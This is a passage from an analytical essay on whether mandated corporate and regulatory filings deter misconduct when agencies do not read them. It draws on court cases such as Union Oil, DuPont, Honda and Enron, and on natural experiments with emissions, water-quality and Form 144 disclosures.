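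In 2015 The Regulatory Review ran a seven-part debate about the book. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) opened it with *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, which urged policymakers to work out which problems need serious regulation. The economist Ginger Jin replied that the book assumes disclosure works only when consumers use it. She pointed to dialysis clinics that were rated poorly by Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people. Death rates among their patients fell after the ratings were published, even though the ratings did not change how many patients the clinics had. This is suggestive, but clinics tend to improve after an unusually bad year anyway. She also cited large companies that promised to cut pollution once they had to report toxic releases, and large water utilities that committed fewer violations once they had to disclose contaminant levels. The contributor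 who objected to the iTunes example added that listed companies' filings support lawsuits when the filings prove false, and that preparing a disclosure may prompt a firm to examine itself.

In The Regulatory Review's *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease*, law professor Lauren Willis accepted that disclosure fails but called it "a fig leaf for not regulating". She blamed laws that let a firm do almost anything to its customers as long as the small print mentions it. Because Ben-Shahar and Schneider blame the small print instead, she argued, they have no useful reform to offer.

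Their answer, *Response to Disclosurites* in The Regulatory Review, dismissed the successes as few and modest beside the failures. It also narrowed their claim to disclosures that one party to a transaction makes to the other. They wrote that the book is not about reporting income to the tax authorities or emissions to the US Environmental Protection Agency, because the government collects that information to enforce rules.

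The authors exempt reports like the plant's form from their claim that disclosure fails, because the government uses such reports. But the government does not use an unread filing, at least when it arrives. It is also not always clear which disclosures are exempt. A public emissions register informs the neighbours as well as the agency, and company annual reports appear to fall inside the claim, because the authors count investor protection among the areas where disclosure has failed. They have not shown whether unread filings work or fail.

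### How much of the failure case applies to filings

The findings about ordinary readers mostly do not apply to disclosures like emissions forms. A shopper has to understand a disclosure before paying, but an emissions form stays useful for as long as somebody might investigate or sue. Its eventual reader is likely to be an engineer, lawyer or reporter who wants the information and knows what to look for. Specialists can still be biased, however. In an experiment modelled on American rules for disclosing researchers' financial interests, Bruton and Sacco found that reviewers' judgments tended to follow their own interests or those of their institution.

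It is less clear whether moral licensing carries over. A manager who has reported 40 tonnes might feel that the agency has had fair warning and could object, but none of these experiments tested that. In Sah and Loewenstein's study, advisers who had chosen their conflict of interest did not give significantly worse advice when they had to disclose it, but that comparison included only 48 advisers.

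Overload affects agencies as well as shoppers, because each new form takes up the attention of the same few officials, just as each new label takes up a shopper's. Searchable old files help an investigator who already suspects something, but they do much less to help an official notice a problem that nobody had thought to look for.

A firm may pad a filing as readily as a contract, and a disclosure can also protect the firm that makes it. Cain and colleagues (2005) noted that disclosure can reduce an adviser's legal liability, and Willis would forbid firms to use it as a legal defense. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019) ran four studies of fraudulent deals and found that clauses people had not read when signing still harmed them after they discovered the deception. The plant's owner might tell a court that the agency had known about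 the 40 tonnes for years and never objected. Whether that argument succeeds, and how far, depends on the law, but where it does, the prospect of later liability gives the owner less reason to cut emissions.

Willis agrees with the book that legislators who have required a disclosure tend to act as if they had solved the problem. This tendency may do even more harm with filings than with consumer disclosures. Voters run into useless small print whenever they install software, but a useless form in an agency's computer bothers only the firm that fills it in, so legislators may hear little about it. Still, nobody in the debate measured how often a disclosure duty replaces a stricter rule. Lawmakers often settle on disclosure as a compromise, and where an emissions limit never had the votes, disclosure did not replace one.

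## Case histories: filings read late, or read by someone else

In five American cases, misconduct came to light through what companies had filed, or through what they had left out.

### A refinery's reports become evidence against it

Under the American Clean Water Act, a factory needs a permit to discharge waste into a river or bay. The permit sets limits, and the factory must test its own discharges and regularly report the results, including any violations, to the authorities. An employee certifies each report "under penalty of law". Private citizens can also sue over the violations, and in the 1980s a court could impose penalties of up to $10,000 a day for each one.

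Union Oil ran a refinery on San Pablo Bay. It is unclear how closely the California water board that issued the refinery's permit read the company's reports. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, went through the reports for 1979 to 1983, counted 76 violations and sued in June 1984. Union Oil blamed about 50 of the violations on two very wet winters and several others on sampling errors. After a five-day trial, the judge excused all 76.

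The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision for 74 of them in *Sierra Club v. Union Oil Company of California* (1987). The permit had no exception for events beyond the company's control, and the refinery's storm basins could handle only the sort of storm expected once in ten years. The court also ruled that a company "may not impeach its own reports" by claiming sampling mistakes. It reasoned that allowing this would reward sloppy laboratory work and make it considerably risky for campaign groups to sue, because the company might hold private evidence that its public reports were wrong.

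Under such a rule, the coating plant's manager could not report 40 tonnes and later claim the meter was wrong. A claimant would need little evidence beyond the form. But the rule also makes an honest report riskier for the firm, which gives the manager a reason to leave out bad results. Criminal penalties for knowingly false reports discourage such omissions. The Sierra Club alleged that Union Oil had concealed some violations, and the appeals court let the group add unreported violations to its case.

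The threat from old reports soon weakened. In July 1988 the Ninth Circuit reinstated its ruling on condition that the Sierra Club prove the violations were continuing or likely to recur, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Union Oil Co. of Cal* (1988). According to the same publication's summary, the trial court held that December that a violation is continuing if the company exceeds the same limit again, or if a violation recurs and the company has not completely removed the cause. A firm can therefore defeat a citizens' suit by fixing the problem permanently. That gives firms a direct incentive to improve, but a plant could still pollute for nine years, repair the leak in the tenth, and face little risk of its neighbours using the old reports against it.

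The Sierra Club could not have counted the violations if the reports had been confidential. The rulings made Union Oil liable, but they do not show whether its wastewater became cleaner.

### DuPont leaves out a blood test

A company that expects its reports to be used as evidence may prefer not to send them. In 1981, DuPont studied pregnant workers and their babies and found the first direct evidence that the chemical PFOA crosses the human placenta. The substantial-risk rule required DuPont to send the results to the EPA immediately, but DuPont did not.

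In May 1997 the EPA asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA under the plant's hazardous waste permit. DuPont replied in June and again left out the 1981 results. The EPA learned of them only in March 2001, from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained the documents through a lawsuit against DuPont over contaminated drinking water. In early 2004 EPA staff checked the permit records and confirmed that the results were missing.

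The 1997 reply became evidence against DuPont seven years after the company filed it. Reading it more carefully in 1997 would probably not have helped, because an official cannot tell what a company has left out without another source to compare it with.

DuPont settled in December 2005. Nakayama (2005), the EPA's head of enforcement, explained the terms in *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order*. Seven of the eight alleged violations were failures to report substantial risks under the Toxic Substances Control Act, and the eighth was the incomplete reply of 1997, under the hazardous waste law. DuPont paid a $10.25 million penalty and agreed to spend another $6.25 million on safer chemistry teaching in local schools and on research into whether its products break down into PFOA. ENR, a construction industry magazine, reported that DuPont settled "without any admission of liability".

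The penalty could in theory have been far larger. For the 1981 results alone, the EPA could multiply the maximum daily fine by the nearly 20 years of silence. Nakayama's memo also shows how two legal arguments could have reduced the result:

| If the judge had decided that | Maximum penalty for withholding the 1981 results |
| --- | --- |
| Every day of silence counted at the full rate | $183.8 million |
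| Only days in the five years before the complaint counted | $16.6 million |
| The silence had not directly disrupted the EPA's work, so one-thirtieth of the full rate applied | $6.1 million |
| The time limit barred the claim altogether | Nothing |

If DuPont had won on both the five-year limit and the one-thirtieth rate, the maximum would have been about $550,000. The EPA settled all eight counts for less than 6% of the theoretical maximum for this count alone. The penalty was still the largest civil administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained under an environmental law, according to EPA (2005).

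The case may have made other companies more forthcoming. Nakayama wrote that reports of substantial risks had increased significantly since the EPA filed its first complaint in July 2004. He gave no figures, and he was trying to persuade the agency's appeals board to approve the settlement. But the economic models predict such an increase after a visible penalty, although more reporting does not necessarily mean safer chemicals.

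This route depended on somebody suspecting harm and suing, because the lawsuit forced DuPont to hand over its internal documents. Public filings were not necessary, because the EPA could punish DuPont for withholding information from the agency whether or not anyone else would have seen it.

### Honda reports 28 claims while its rivals report 1,700

After a tyre defect on Ford Explorers killed more than 200 people, Congress passed the TREAD Act of 2000. The act requires carmakers to send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) quarterly reports listing every claim that a defect caused a death or injury. Between July 2003 and June 2014, Honda reported 1,114 such claims and left out 1,729, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *U.S. regulators hit Honda with record fine of $70 million*. Nawaguna (2015) reported in Fortune that eight of the missing cases involved ruptured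 air bags made by Takata, whose air bags were already being recalled in huge numbers.

In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in December 2014, Honda admitted breaking the reporting rules. Its staff had failed to enter the date of some claims in a database, so the system skipped them. Others were left out because of coding faults, and Honda had wrongly read the rules as excluding certain third-party documents. It paid $35 million for failing to report death and injury claims and another $35 million for failing to report warranty claims and similar records. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2015) explained that $35 million was the most Congress allowed for each series of violations. The first penalty was about $20,000 for each unreported death or injury claim.

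NHTSA had good reason to suspect a problem years earlier. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle* (2015) describes an unnamed carmaker whose figures match Honda's. Two NHTSA employees phoned the company in late 2011 or early 2012 about inconsistencies in its reports. The company never fully explained them, and the agency took no enforcement action until the company admitted the omissions in October 2014. NHTSA had the power to inspect carmakers' records but had never used it. The head of its defects office told the auditors that it relied on an "honor system".

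The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a campaign group, found the gap by comparing public totals. On 15 October 2014 it wrote to NHTSA that General Motors had reported 1,716 death and injury claims for 2013 and Toyota 1,774, while Honda had reported 28. Honda briefed the agency two days later. It had already ordered an outside audit in September, after somebody noticed discrepancies, according to a company fact sheet reproduced by Autoblog (2014). NHTSA opened its investigation on 30 October, and its *Honda EWR Reporting* (2014) mentions both information about unreported Takata claims and information from Honda. The campaign group may have added pressure, but NHTSA had the same totals and could have compared them itself, so public access was useful but not essential in this case.

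The settlement required written procedures, annual training and two outside audits, with the results made public. These measures improve what Honda files. They count as discipline only if better reports lead to earlier recalls, which requires someone at NHTSA to understand the reports.

Disclosure did not bring a prompt recall of General Motors cars with faulty ignition switches, which could turn off while the car was moving and disable the air bags. In June 2007 the company gave NHTSA a police report that identified the switch as a possible reason the air bags had failed in a fatal crash. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the report, but neither noted the link. The recalls began in 2014. By June 2015 the company's compensation fund had approved 114 death claims, according to an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

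### Enron's readers protect themselves

Enron's annual report for 2000 listed more than 50 pages of affiliated businesses, many of them outside its consolidated accounts. Footnote 16 described dealings with related parties, including partnerships run by one of Enron's senior officers. The previous year's report had a similar footnote.

The SEC had finished its last review of Enron in February 1999. It aimed to review each company every three years, so the next review was not due until 2002. Enron's rapid growth and change of business did not prompt an earlier one. SEC staff told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that Enron's 2000 report would not have met their other criteria for a review either.

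Some outsiders were already wary of Enron. One large institutional investor kept the company out of its actively managed portfolio as early as 1998, partly because so many of Enron's entities were off the balance sheet. The short seller James Chanos studied Enron's filings and, in late 2000, began betting that its share price would fall. In March 2001, Bethany McLean asked in Fortune magazine how the company made its money.

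Press reports eventually prompted the SEC to act. In August 2001 its staff decided to examine Enron's next annual report, and at about the same time its Fort Worth office opened an informal inquiry. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December and never submitted the report, which was due the following April.

The Senate staff thought that a review of the 2000 report would probably have raised questions about footnote 16. They may be right, but the SEC's earlier reviews give reason for doubt. Its review of the 1996 report took three days and produced no comments. The next review produced 15 comments, but few had much to do with the practices that later brought the company down.

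Chanos and McLean needed Enron's public filings. But a short seller profits from a company's decline, and an investor who avoids the shares protects only its own clients. Neither has to persuade the company to behave better, and there is no sign that Enron's behavior improved.

### Academics find options with convenient dates

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. Suppose the share trades at $50 today but traded at $40 three weeks ago. If the company backdates the option by pretending the grant was made three weeks ago, the executive can buy at $40 and is immediately $10 a share better off.

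Companies report option grants to the SEC, and David Yermack, a finance professor, published a study of grants and share prices in 1997. The Spokesman-Review reported that Erik Lie, another finance professor, extended this work using data from companies' filings to shareholders. He examined 5,977 grants made between 1992 and 2002 and found that share prices tended to dip just before the grant date and climb just after it. Granting options shortly before good company news might produce that pattern without false dates, but the whole market also tended to rise after the grants, which executives could hardly have predicted so often. CNNMoney's *A study in CEO greed* (2006) describes Lie's 2005 paper as the first evidence that backdating was widespread. The SEC had previously investigated a few individual cases.

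The evidence was still indirect, because some executives might really have been able to forecast the market, as Lie and his colleague Randall Heron acknowledged in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* A change in the reporting deadline allowed a better test. Since 29 August 2002, companies have had to report a grant within two business days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stock Options*. Heron and Lie found no pattern of quickly rising prices when companies reported on the day of the grant, but the pattern persisted when they reported late, according to *Options Study Becomes Required Reading*. Executives who could forecast the market should have done well in both groups, whereas backdating works only when there is a delay in reporting.

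A prompt report can therefore prevent this kind of misconduct even if nobody reads it, because a company that reports a grant today cannot later claim to have made it on a day when the stock was cheaper. A confidential filing with a reliable time stamp would have the same effect, though somebody would still have to notice which companies filed late. If the honest companies were also the ones that filed on time, the comparison exaggerates the deadline's effect.

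PLANSPONSOR's *Study Finds Options Backdating a Common Practice* reports that Heron and Lie later examined 39,888 grants at 7,774 companies and concluded that 2,270 of the companies appeared to have backdated some. That is 29% of the companies, although a statistical pattern does not prove that any particular one cheated. The SEC, the Justice Department and state prosecutors opened investigations. The academics could not punish anyone, but they had shown investigators that a few odd cases were part of a much wider pattern.

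### Cases that came to light

These five histories are enough to reject the claim that a filing achieves nothing unless the agency reads it on arrival. They are much less useful for judging how often filings work, because each became known only when somebody discovered the misconduct, usually after a long wait.

| Case | Start of the conduct or omission | First serious challenge | Delay | Did the challenge need a public filing? |
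| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Union Oil | Violations from 1979 | Lawsuit, 1984 | 5 years | Yes |
| DuPont | Withheld results, 1981 | Lawyer's documents reach the EPA, 2001 | 20 years | No |
| Honda | Missing claims from 2003 | Company's audit and campaign group's letter, 2014 | 11 years | No, though it helped |
| Enron | Footnote in the report filed in March 2000 | Fortune article, March 2001 | 1 year | Yes |
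| Backdating | Grants from 1992 | Lie's paper, 2005 | 13 years | Yes |

In most of these cases, people read the filings too late to prevent the harm. Residents near DuPont's plant had been drinking contaminated water for years, and Enron's employees lost their jobs and much of their retirement savings. Reading Enron's filings a year earlier would not have changed the outcome much, because the company was already in deep trouble.

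But a collection of scandals also leaves out the successes. If the coating plant's manager repairs a seal because a lawyer might one day read the form, no lawsuit or news story follows, so filings look less effective than they are. Leaving out firms that misbehaved and were never caught has the opposite effect. Natural experiments avoid both problems.

### Who finds corporate fraud

A count of many cases can at least show whether Enron's mix of outsiders was unusual. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) collected all the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who revealed each one.

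| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Employees | 19% |
| Industry regulators | 16% |
| Media | 14% |
| Auditors | 14% |
| SEC | 6% |

Other actors revealed the rest, including industry regulators, which oversee a particular trade rather than the stock market. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, people whose job was to look for fraud found only 35% of the cases. Afterwards they found slightly more than half. The shares changed a little between versions of the study. In the later version, employees revealed 17% of the 216 cases, according to Whistleblower Network News' *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010).

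So the SEC rarely exposes fraud in the accounts it receives, and outsiders matter a good deal. But not every fraud the SEC missed came to light through public filings. An employee usually knows about a fraud from working at the company, and a reporter may start from an annual report or from a phone call. The count records who revealed each fraud, and several of these people could have done so even if the accounts had been confidential. The media's 14% is therefore only a rough guide to how much fraud newspapers uncover by reading filings.

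Rewards seem to affect who comes forward. Whistleblowers who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, and the 2007 paper found that such payments influenced detection without producing more frivolous suits. The published version, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), found that the prospect of a better reputation was generally a weak incentive, except for journalists. This is a problem for any system that relies on volunteers to read filings. Nobody makes money by discovering that a small plant's solvent emissions have doubled, whereas short sellers can profit from what they find in a listed company's accounts.

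The count also includes only frauds that somebody detected. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same three economists, estimates how many stay hidden. When Enron collapsed, so did its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and investors, journalists and regulators examined them with unusual suspicion. If these companies had been no more dishonest than others, any extra fraud discovered among them shows how much normally goes undetected. The paper estimates that only about a third of frauds are detected in ordinary times, and that about 10% of large listed companies are committing securities fraud in any given year. The true share detected could be lower, since even the extra scrutiny must have missed some frauds.

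These are large companies with audited public accounts and many professional readers. If their chance of exposure is one in three, Becker's condition implies that the penalty must be at least three times the gain to make fraud unprofitable, and more if some exposed firms escape punishment.

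## Natural experiments with public filings

The economic models predict that a public filing will improve a firm's conduct even if the agency ignores it, as long as someone else reads it. To test this, some researchers compare firms before and after their filings became public. Others study cases where one source of pressure changes, such as when a newspaper closes or a court makes lawsuits harder, while the duty to file stays the same.

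In each of these studies, regulators read at least some of the information. The studies can therefore show, at most, an improvement that does not seem to result from agency review, for instance because the agency had the same information all along.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1986 Congress required American manufacturers to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release into the air, water and land. Most of these releases are legal. The EPA publishes each plant's reports in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) recounts that Congress added the requirement at the last minute. Neither the EPA nor most environmental groups took much interest, because disclosure seemed weak compared with pollution limits backed by penalties.

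Reported releases then fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999. The law seems to have reduced toxic pollution even though it didn't require anyone to pollute less. The EPA inspected only about 3% of the reports each year, according to *Environmental Regulation vs. Environmental Information* (Harrison and Antweiler, 1999).

Nobody tracked toxic releases nationally before 1987, so, as Bui (2005) points out in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, there is no direct way to test how plants responded when reporting began. Earlier estimates were far off. In 1985 Congressman Henry Waxman estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, which industry called paranoid, but the first reports put the total at 2.7 billion pounds.

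Some of the fall had other causes. Graham and Miller traced 40% of the total reduction in releases to rivers and other surface water to three pulp and paper mills. One had closed, one had cut production because demand was weak, and one had installed new equipment under a legal settlement with the EPA. But American manufacturing output rose by 48% between 1991 and 1999, so releases might have grown without new pressure on firms to cut them. The 46% fall therefore doesn't measure the effect of disclosure, which could have been smaller or larger.

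Bui looked for the causes in oil refining, where plants cannot easily switch to unlisted chemicals. Refineries became much cleaner, but their toxic air releases closely tracked their emissions of ordinary air pollutants, which the government limits directly, and fell as they spent more on controlling those pollutants. She concluded that disclosure may have contributed, but that much of the reduction was a by-product of conventional regulation. Releases reported to Canada's inventory fell by 36% in three years, and Harrison and Antweiler attributed most of that reduction to regulation.

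But disclosure may have helped bring about some of that regulation. Graham and Miller write that the unexpectedly large totals added momentum to the debate that led to the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, which introduced new controls on toxic air pollution. Bui found that refineries had lower toxic emissions per unit of output in states with strict goals for reducing toxic releases. She thinks the most likely way the inventory reduced refineries' emissions is that state and local governments used its figures to justify tougher rules. If she is right, national or state totals could put pressure on a plant even if no official ever read that plant's form.

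Some executives also seem to have reacted before anyone had made a new rule. Jin noted in The Regulatory Review that some large companies promised to cut pollution by as much as 90% before the first reports appeared. According to Graham and Miller, executives had to add up the releases from each plant and sign the reports, and many had never considered the national total before. Those who decided to act mostly wanted to get off the published lists of top polluters by the following year, so they chose quick changes in cleaning, maintenance and materials. This may explain why reported releases fell by 37% in the first five years and by only 10% in the next five. It also suggests that the signing and the expected publicity worked together, so it is hard to credit either one alone.

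### Did investors punish polluters?

If investors sell a company's shares when its pollution figures come out, its executives have a reason to cut emissions even without pressure from the EPA. Harrison and Antweiler summarise three studies that found something like this. Hamilton (1995) reported that companies with large releases were more likely to appear in the news, and that their share prices fell as a result. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies that suffered most from the publicity cut their emissions more than their peers over the next three years. Khanna and colleagues (1998) found that investors kept reacting in later years, penalising companies that got worse and rewarding those that improved.

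Bui found a flaw in this kind of study. The EPA releases the figures for every company on the same day. If shares in polluting industries happen to fall that day because of bad economic news, a hundred companies look like a hundred separate pieces of evidence when there is only one. When she corrected for this, she found no significant reaction among petroleum companies. Her result covers only one industry, but the earlier studies have the same problem, so their results are less certain than they appeared.

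Some of the later cuts may also be the usual improvement after an unusually bad year, as with the dialysis clinics.

### Reductions on paper

The law lets managers estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and choose among several estimation methods. Harrison and Antweiler cite a 1991 EPA study which found that two of the three most common reasons for reported reductions were lower production and a change in estimation method.

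Natan and Miller (1998) found that more than half of the reported reductions in waste came from changes in reporting. A company might describe a process as on-site recycling one year and as in-process recovery, which it does not have to report, the next. The finding covers all the waste that factories produce, most of which they recycle or treat, so it doesn't mean that half of the fall in releases was fictitious. Changes in method can also raise the figures. In 1994, new estimates increased reported methanol emissions at some paper mills tenfold.

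Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, checked companies' reported air emissions against the concentrations that EPA monitors recorded. When reported emissions fell sharply, measured concentrations did not always show a similar drop. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and other plants, so a mismatch does not prove that a particular company misreported, but it is a good reason not to take the reported national figures at face value.

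Errors in public filings can go uncorrected for years. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, noticed that a Boeing plant in Portland, Oregon, had reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. Some chromium compounds cause cancer, and there were schools downwind. None of the 39 people the reporter interviewed had heard about the increase. But the increase never happened; Boeing had started counting all the chromium-containing material it bought, most of which ended up on aircraft or in pollution filters. EPA staff had asked the plant whether its figures were accurate and accepted its answer that they were.

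ProPublica then tried to contact the 200 facilities that seemed to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 companies that replied, 29% found errors in their reports. The reporters had picked the worst-looking figures, so they were bound to find many exaggerated ones. They also acknowledge that fear of bad publicity may have led some companies to revise their numbers downwards. Still, Boeing's figures had been public for years and apparently no journalist or campaign group had acted on them, so outsiders as well as the agency can leave a public filing unread.

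### Power plants with a better baseline

A later programme generally requires American facilities that emit at least 25,000 tons of greenhouse gases a year to report their emissions publicly. Unlike with the inventory, researchers have data from before reporting began. Carbon dioxide data cover power plants of all sizes before and after the requirement took effect, so researchers can compare plants above the threshold with plants below it. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* used a difference-in-differences design and found that disclosing plants cut their emission rates by 7%. The effect was stronger at plants owned by listed companies, which fits the idea that shareholders were the audience.

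But companies that owned both reporting and non-reporting plants shifted some emissions to the plants that did not have to report. This can inflate the estimate twice, because it lowers emissions at the disclosing plants and raises them at the comparison plants. Larger plants might also have switched from coal to gas faster for commercial reasons. I would treat 7% as the most that disclosure achieved there, not as a central estimate.

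### Drinking-water reports

The clearest evidence about publicity comes from water suppliers. Since 1999, every American community water system has had to prepare an annual report for its customers, listing the contaminants it detected and any drinking-water standards it broke. How a system must deliver the report depends on how many people it serves. The table shows the original delivery rules and the number of systems in a later national study.

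| People served | How customers get the report | Systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 or fewer | On request | 25,847 |
| 501 to 9,999 | In a local newspaper or similar | 16,906 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | By mail | 3,732 |
| 100,000 or more | By mail and online | 415 |

Suppliers already had to report violations to their state regulator, so the new duty changed the audience for this information without giving the regulator any new facts about violations.

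*The impacts of the "right to know"* followed 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. In their summary of the study, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, Bennear and Olmstead report that large suppliers broke a rule about once every two years on average before 1998. Once these suppliers had to mail the reports, their total violations fell by 30% to 44%, and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. The main threat to this result is that large suppliers have more money and engineers than small ones, and might have improved faster anyway.

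Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the exercise nationwide, using 46,900 water systems from 1990 to 2001. They matched each system above a size threshold with one below it that was similar in region, ownership, water source and past violations. Systems that had to publish their reports cut health violations by about 33%, from an average of 0.119 a year to about 0.080. The researchers found no effect when they tested false start dates in each year from 1994 to 1997, which suggests that the two groups had been following similar trends.

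Mailing the report added little, if anything, to the effect of publishing it. The effect of publishing held steady through 2001 and did not clearly vary with a county's income, racial makeup, education or politics.

These results changed the researchers' explanation. In Massachusetts, Bennear and Olmstead had favoured political pressure. They thought disclosure was unlikely to have worked inside the suppliers, which already knew about their own violations. After the national study, Baker and colleagues thought it more likely that operators had learned how to prevent violations and improved their processes. They reasoned that angry customers should have had more influence in some places than in others.

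But their own comparison makes that explanation doubtful, because the small systems also had to prepare reports, even if they only handed them out on request. If preparing a report taught operators to run a system better, the small systems should have improved too, and the comparison would have cancelled out that gain. Instead, their average violations rose slightly. The 33% looks more like an effect of publishing the report than of writing it, though a small supplier may have taken less care over a report it expected nobody to request. The lack of variation between counties is weak evidence against public pressure, because county averages describe a particular supplier's customers only crudely, and managers can fear embarrassment in any county.

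Two weaknesses remain. Baker and colleagues could no longer detect an effect when they left out systems serving more than 10,000 people and fully controlled for size, so the larger suppliers may account for most of it. Recorded violations also depend partly on how suppliers take samples. Earlier research in Massachusetts found that some suppliers sampled strategically to avoid recording violations, and Baker and colleagues could not tell from the national data whether the reports encouraged this. They did check whether suppliers had simply added more disinfectant, which kills microbes but can leave harmful by-products. Violations for by-products did not rise, although these were rare to begin with.

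### Mine-safety records and attention

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. These records, largely citations written by government inspectors, were already public elsewhere, so neither the safety regulator nor the public gained new information. The change was that investors began to see the records in a document they already read.

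*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compares mines whose owners were registered with the SEC to other mines. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, gives the estimates from a version of the paper that covered 151 registered owners. Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. Labour productivity also fell, which suggests that mines changed how they worked, since relabelling injuries would not have reduced productivity.

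Moving the records seems to have mattered because investors were more likely to notice a list of citations in the annual report. Anyone could already look the records up, but a fund manager choosing between mining companies probably wouldn't search a safety database. Share prices support this explanation. An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that a company lost 0.39% of its value on average when it disclosed an imminent danger order, which an inspector issues when miners face immediate serious harm. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $3.9 million. Christensen and colleagues also found evidence in mutual funds' shareholdings that investors had become more aware of safety.

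Executives may also have paid more attention. The people who sign a company's financial reports are more senior than the people who run a mine, and some may have been seeing the mine's citations regularly for the first time. The market evidence shows that investors noticed, but it can't rule out this internal effect.

Timing is the main threat to the estimates. In April 2010, three months before Dodd-Frank became law, an explosion killed 29 miners at a West Virginia mine belonging to Massey Energy, a listed company. Other listed mine owners may have improved safety because of the disaster and the scrutiny that followed. A comparison with unregistered mines removes the effect of the explosion only if it affected safety equally in both groups.

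*Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting*, a research review by Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2019), notes that firms often change their behaviour because outsiders respond to a disclosure or because the firms expect them to.

### When a local newspaper closes

Newspaper closures test the effect of outside readers more directly, because the firm's legal duties stay the same. *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) compared listed companies' facilities near a newspaper that closed with facilities elsewhere, before and after the closure. After a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15%.

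Newspapers often close where the economy is already declining, and struggling firms may cut corners for the same reason. The researchers tested for this and concluded that local economic conditions did not explain the result. They could count only violations that an agency had caught, which probably biases the estimate downward, because a newspaper's stories may help agencies catch violations. If fewer tips reached officials after a closure, the true increase in misconduct was larger than 1.1%.

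The study is better evidence about newspapers than about filings, since reporters also work from tips. *Press and Leaks* (Campa 2018) comes closer to the question by looking at plants in the Toxics Release Inventory. Plants with more newspapers nearby received more coverage of their emissions and reported lower emissions. This would be expected if managers feared that a reporter would read the inventory. But towns with many newspapers may also have wealthier or better-organised residents who could put pressure on a plant in other ways, and the emissions figures are reported by the plants themselves.

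### Public filings that nobody could find

Some shareholders must file Form 144 when they plan to sell a significant amount of restricted stock, whose resale the law limits. For years, many could file it on paper. The SEC kept the forms in a reading room in Washington, where private vendors scanned them and sold access for roughly $30,000 a year, a price large investors could easily have afforded.

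Levy found in *Hidden Mandatory Disclosure* that investors apparently did not consult the paper forms in the SEC's reading room. Share prices did not react to these filings, either at once or later. In April 2020 the SEC closed the room because of the pandemic and began posting scans on its website. Trading volume then rose by about 10% on the days after a filing.

The sellers' behaviour seems to have changed too. Before April 2020, insiders who filed only on paper avoided losses of about 12.25% over the year after they sold, which suggests they were trading on private information. Once the forms went online, their advantage fell to zero, the same as that of company officers and directors, whose trades had been online all along. Levy estimates that the paper filers avoided about $3.8 billion in losses between 2016 and 2019.

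Of these studies, Levy's comes closest to examining an unread filing. Levy spoke to SEC officials and found that many did not know the paper Form 144s existed or were not monitoring them. The SEC brought its first insider-trading case based on Form 144 data only after the forms became easy to find. For years, shareholders had to complete and sign a public filing, but neither doing so nor the distant prospect of a lawsuit appears to have stopped them from profiting. The form may have little internal effect because a seller learns nothing new by filling it in, whereas a plant manager who has to measure solvent might learn something.

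The timing of the change complicates the result because share prices had just crashed and soon recovered strongly, so anyone who sold in April 2020 was less likely to avoid a loss. The comparison with officers and directors should remove much of this effect, but the paper filers included early investors in newly listed companies, whose shares may have moved differently. Posting the forms also increased both public attention and the risk of an SEC case, so it is unclear from Levy's result which of the two restrained the sellers.

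Cordis, Hsu and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in American states that introduced or strengthened freedom-of-information laws, which let people request documents from government agencies. Toxic emissions at local facilities fell afterwards, and the result held when they compared pairs of facilities on either side of a state border. Stronger laws also led to more requests to state environmental agencies. The reductions were concentrated in states with lenient environmental policies and more public corruption, so outside readers may matter most where regulators are least active. However, states that expanded access to records may also have become tougher on polluters in other ways, and comparing facilities across a border does not rule this out.

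Making figures easier to use can also direct firms' efforts towards the wrong target. In *Information Disclosure Policy*, Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp examined what happened when states selected and distributed inventory data about their own plants. The pounds released fell, but the risk to health hardly changed. The inventory counts a pound of a mild irritant the same as a pound of a potent carcinogen, so a company can improve its ranking by cutting whichever chemical is cheapest to cut.

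### When lawsuits become harder

Investors can sue a listed company for misleading them in its public filings. If that threat deters companies, misreporting should increase when courts weaken it.

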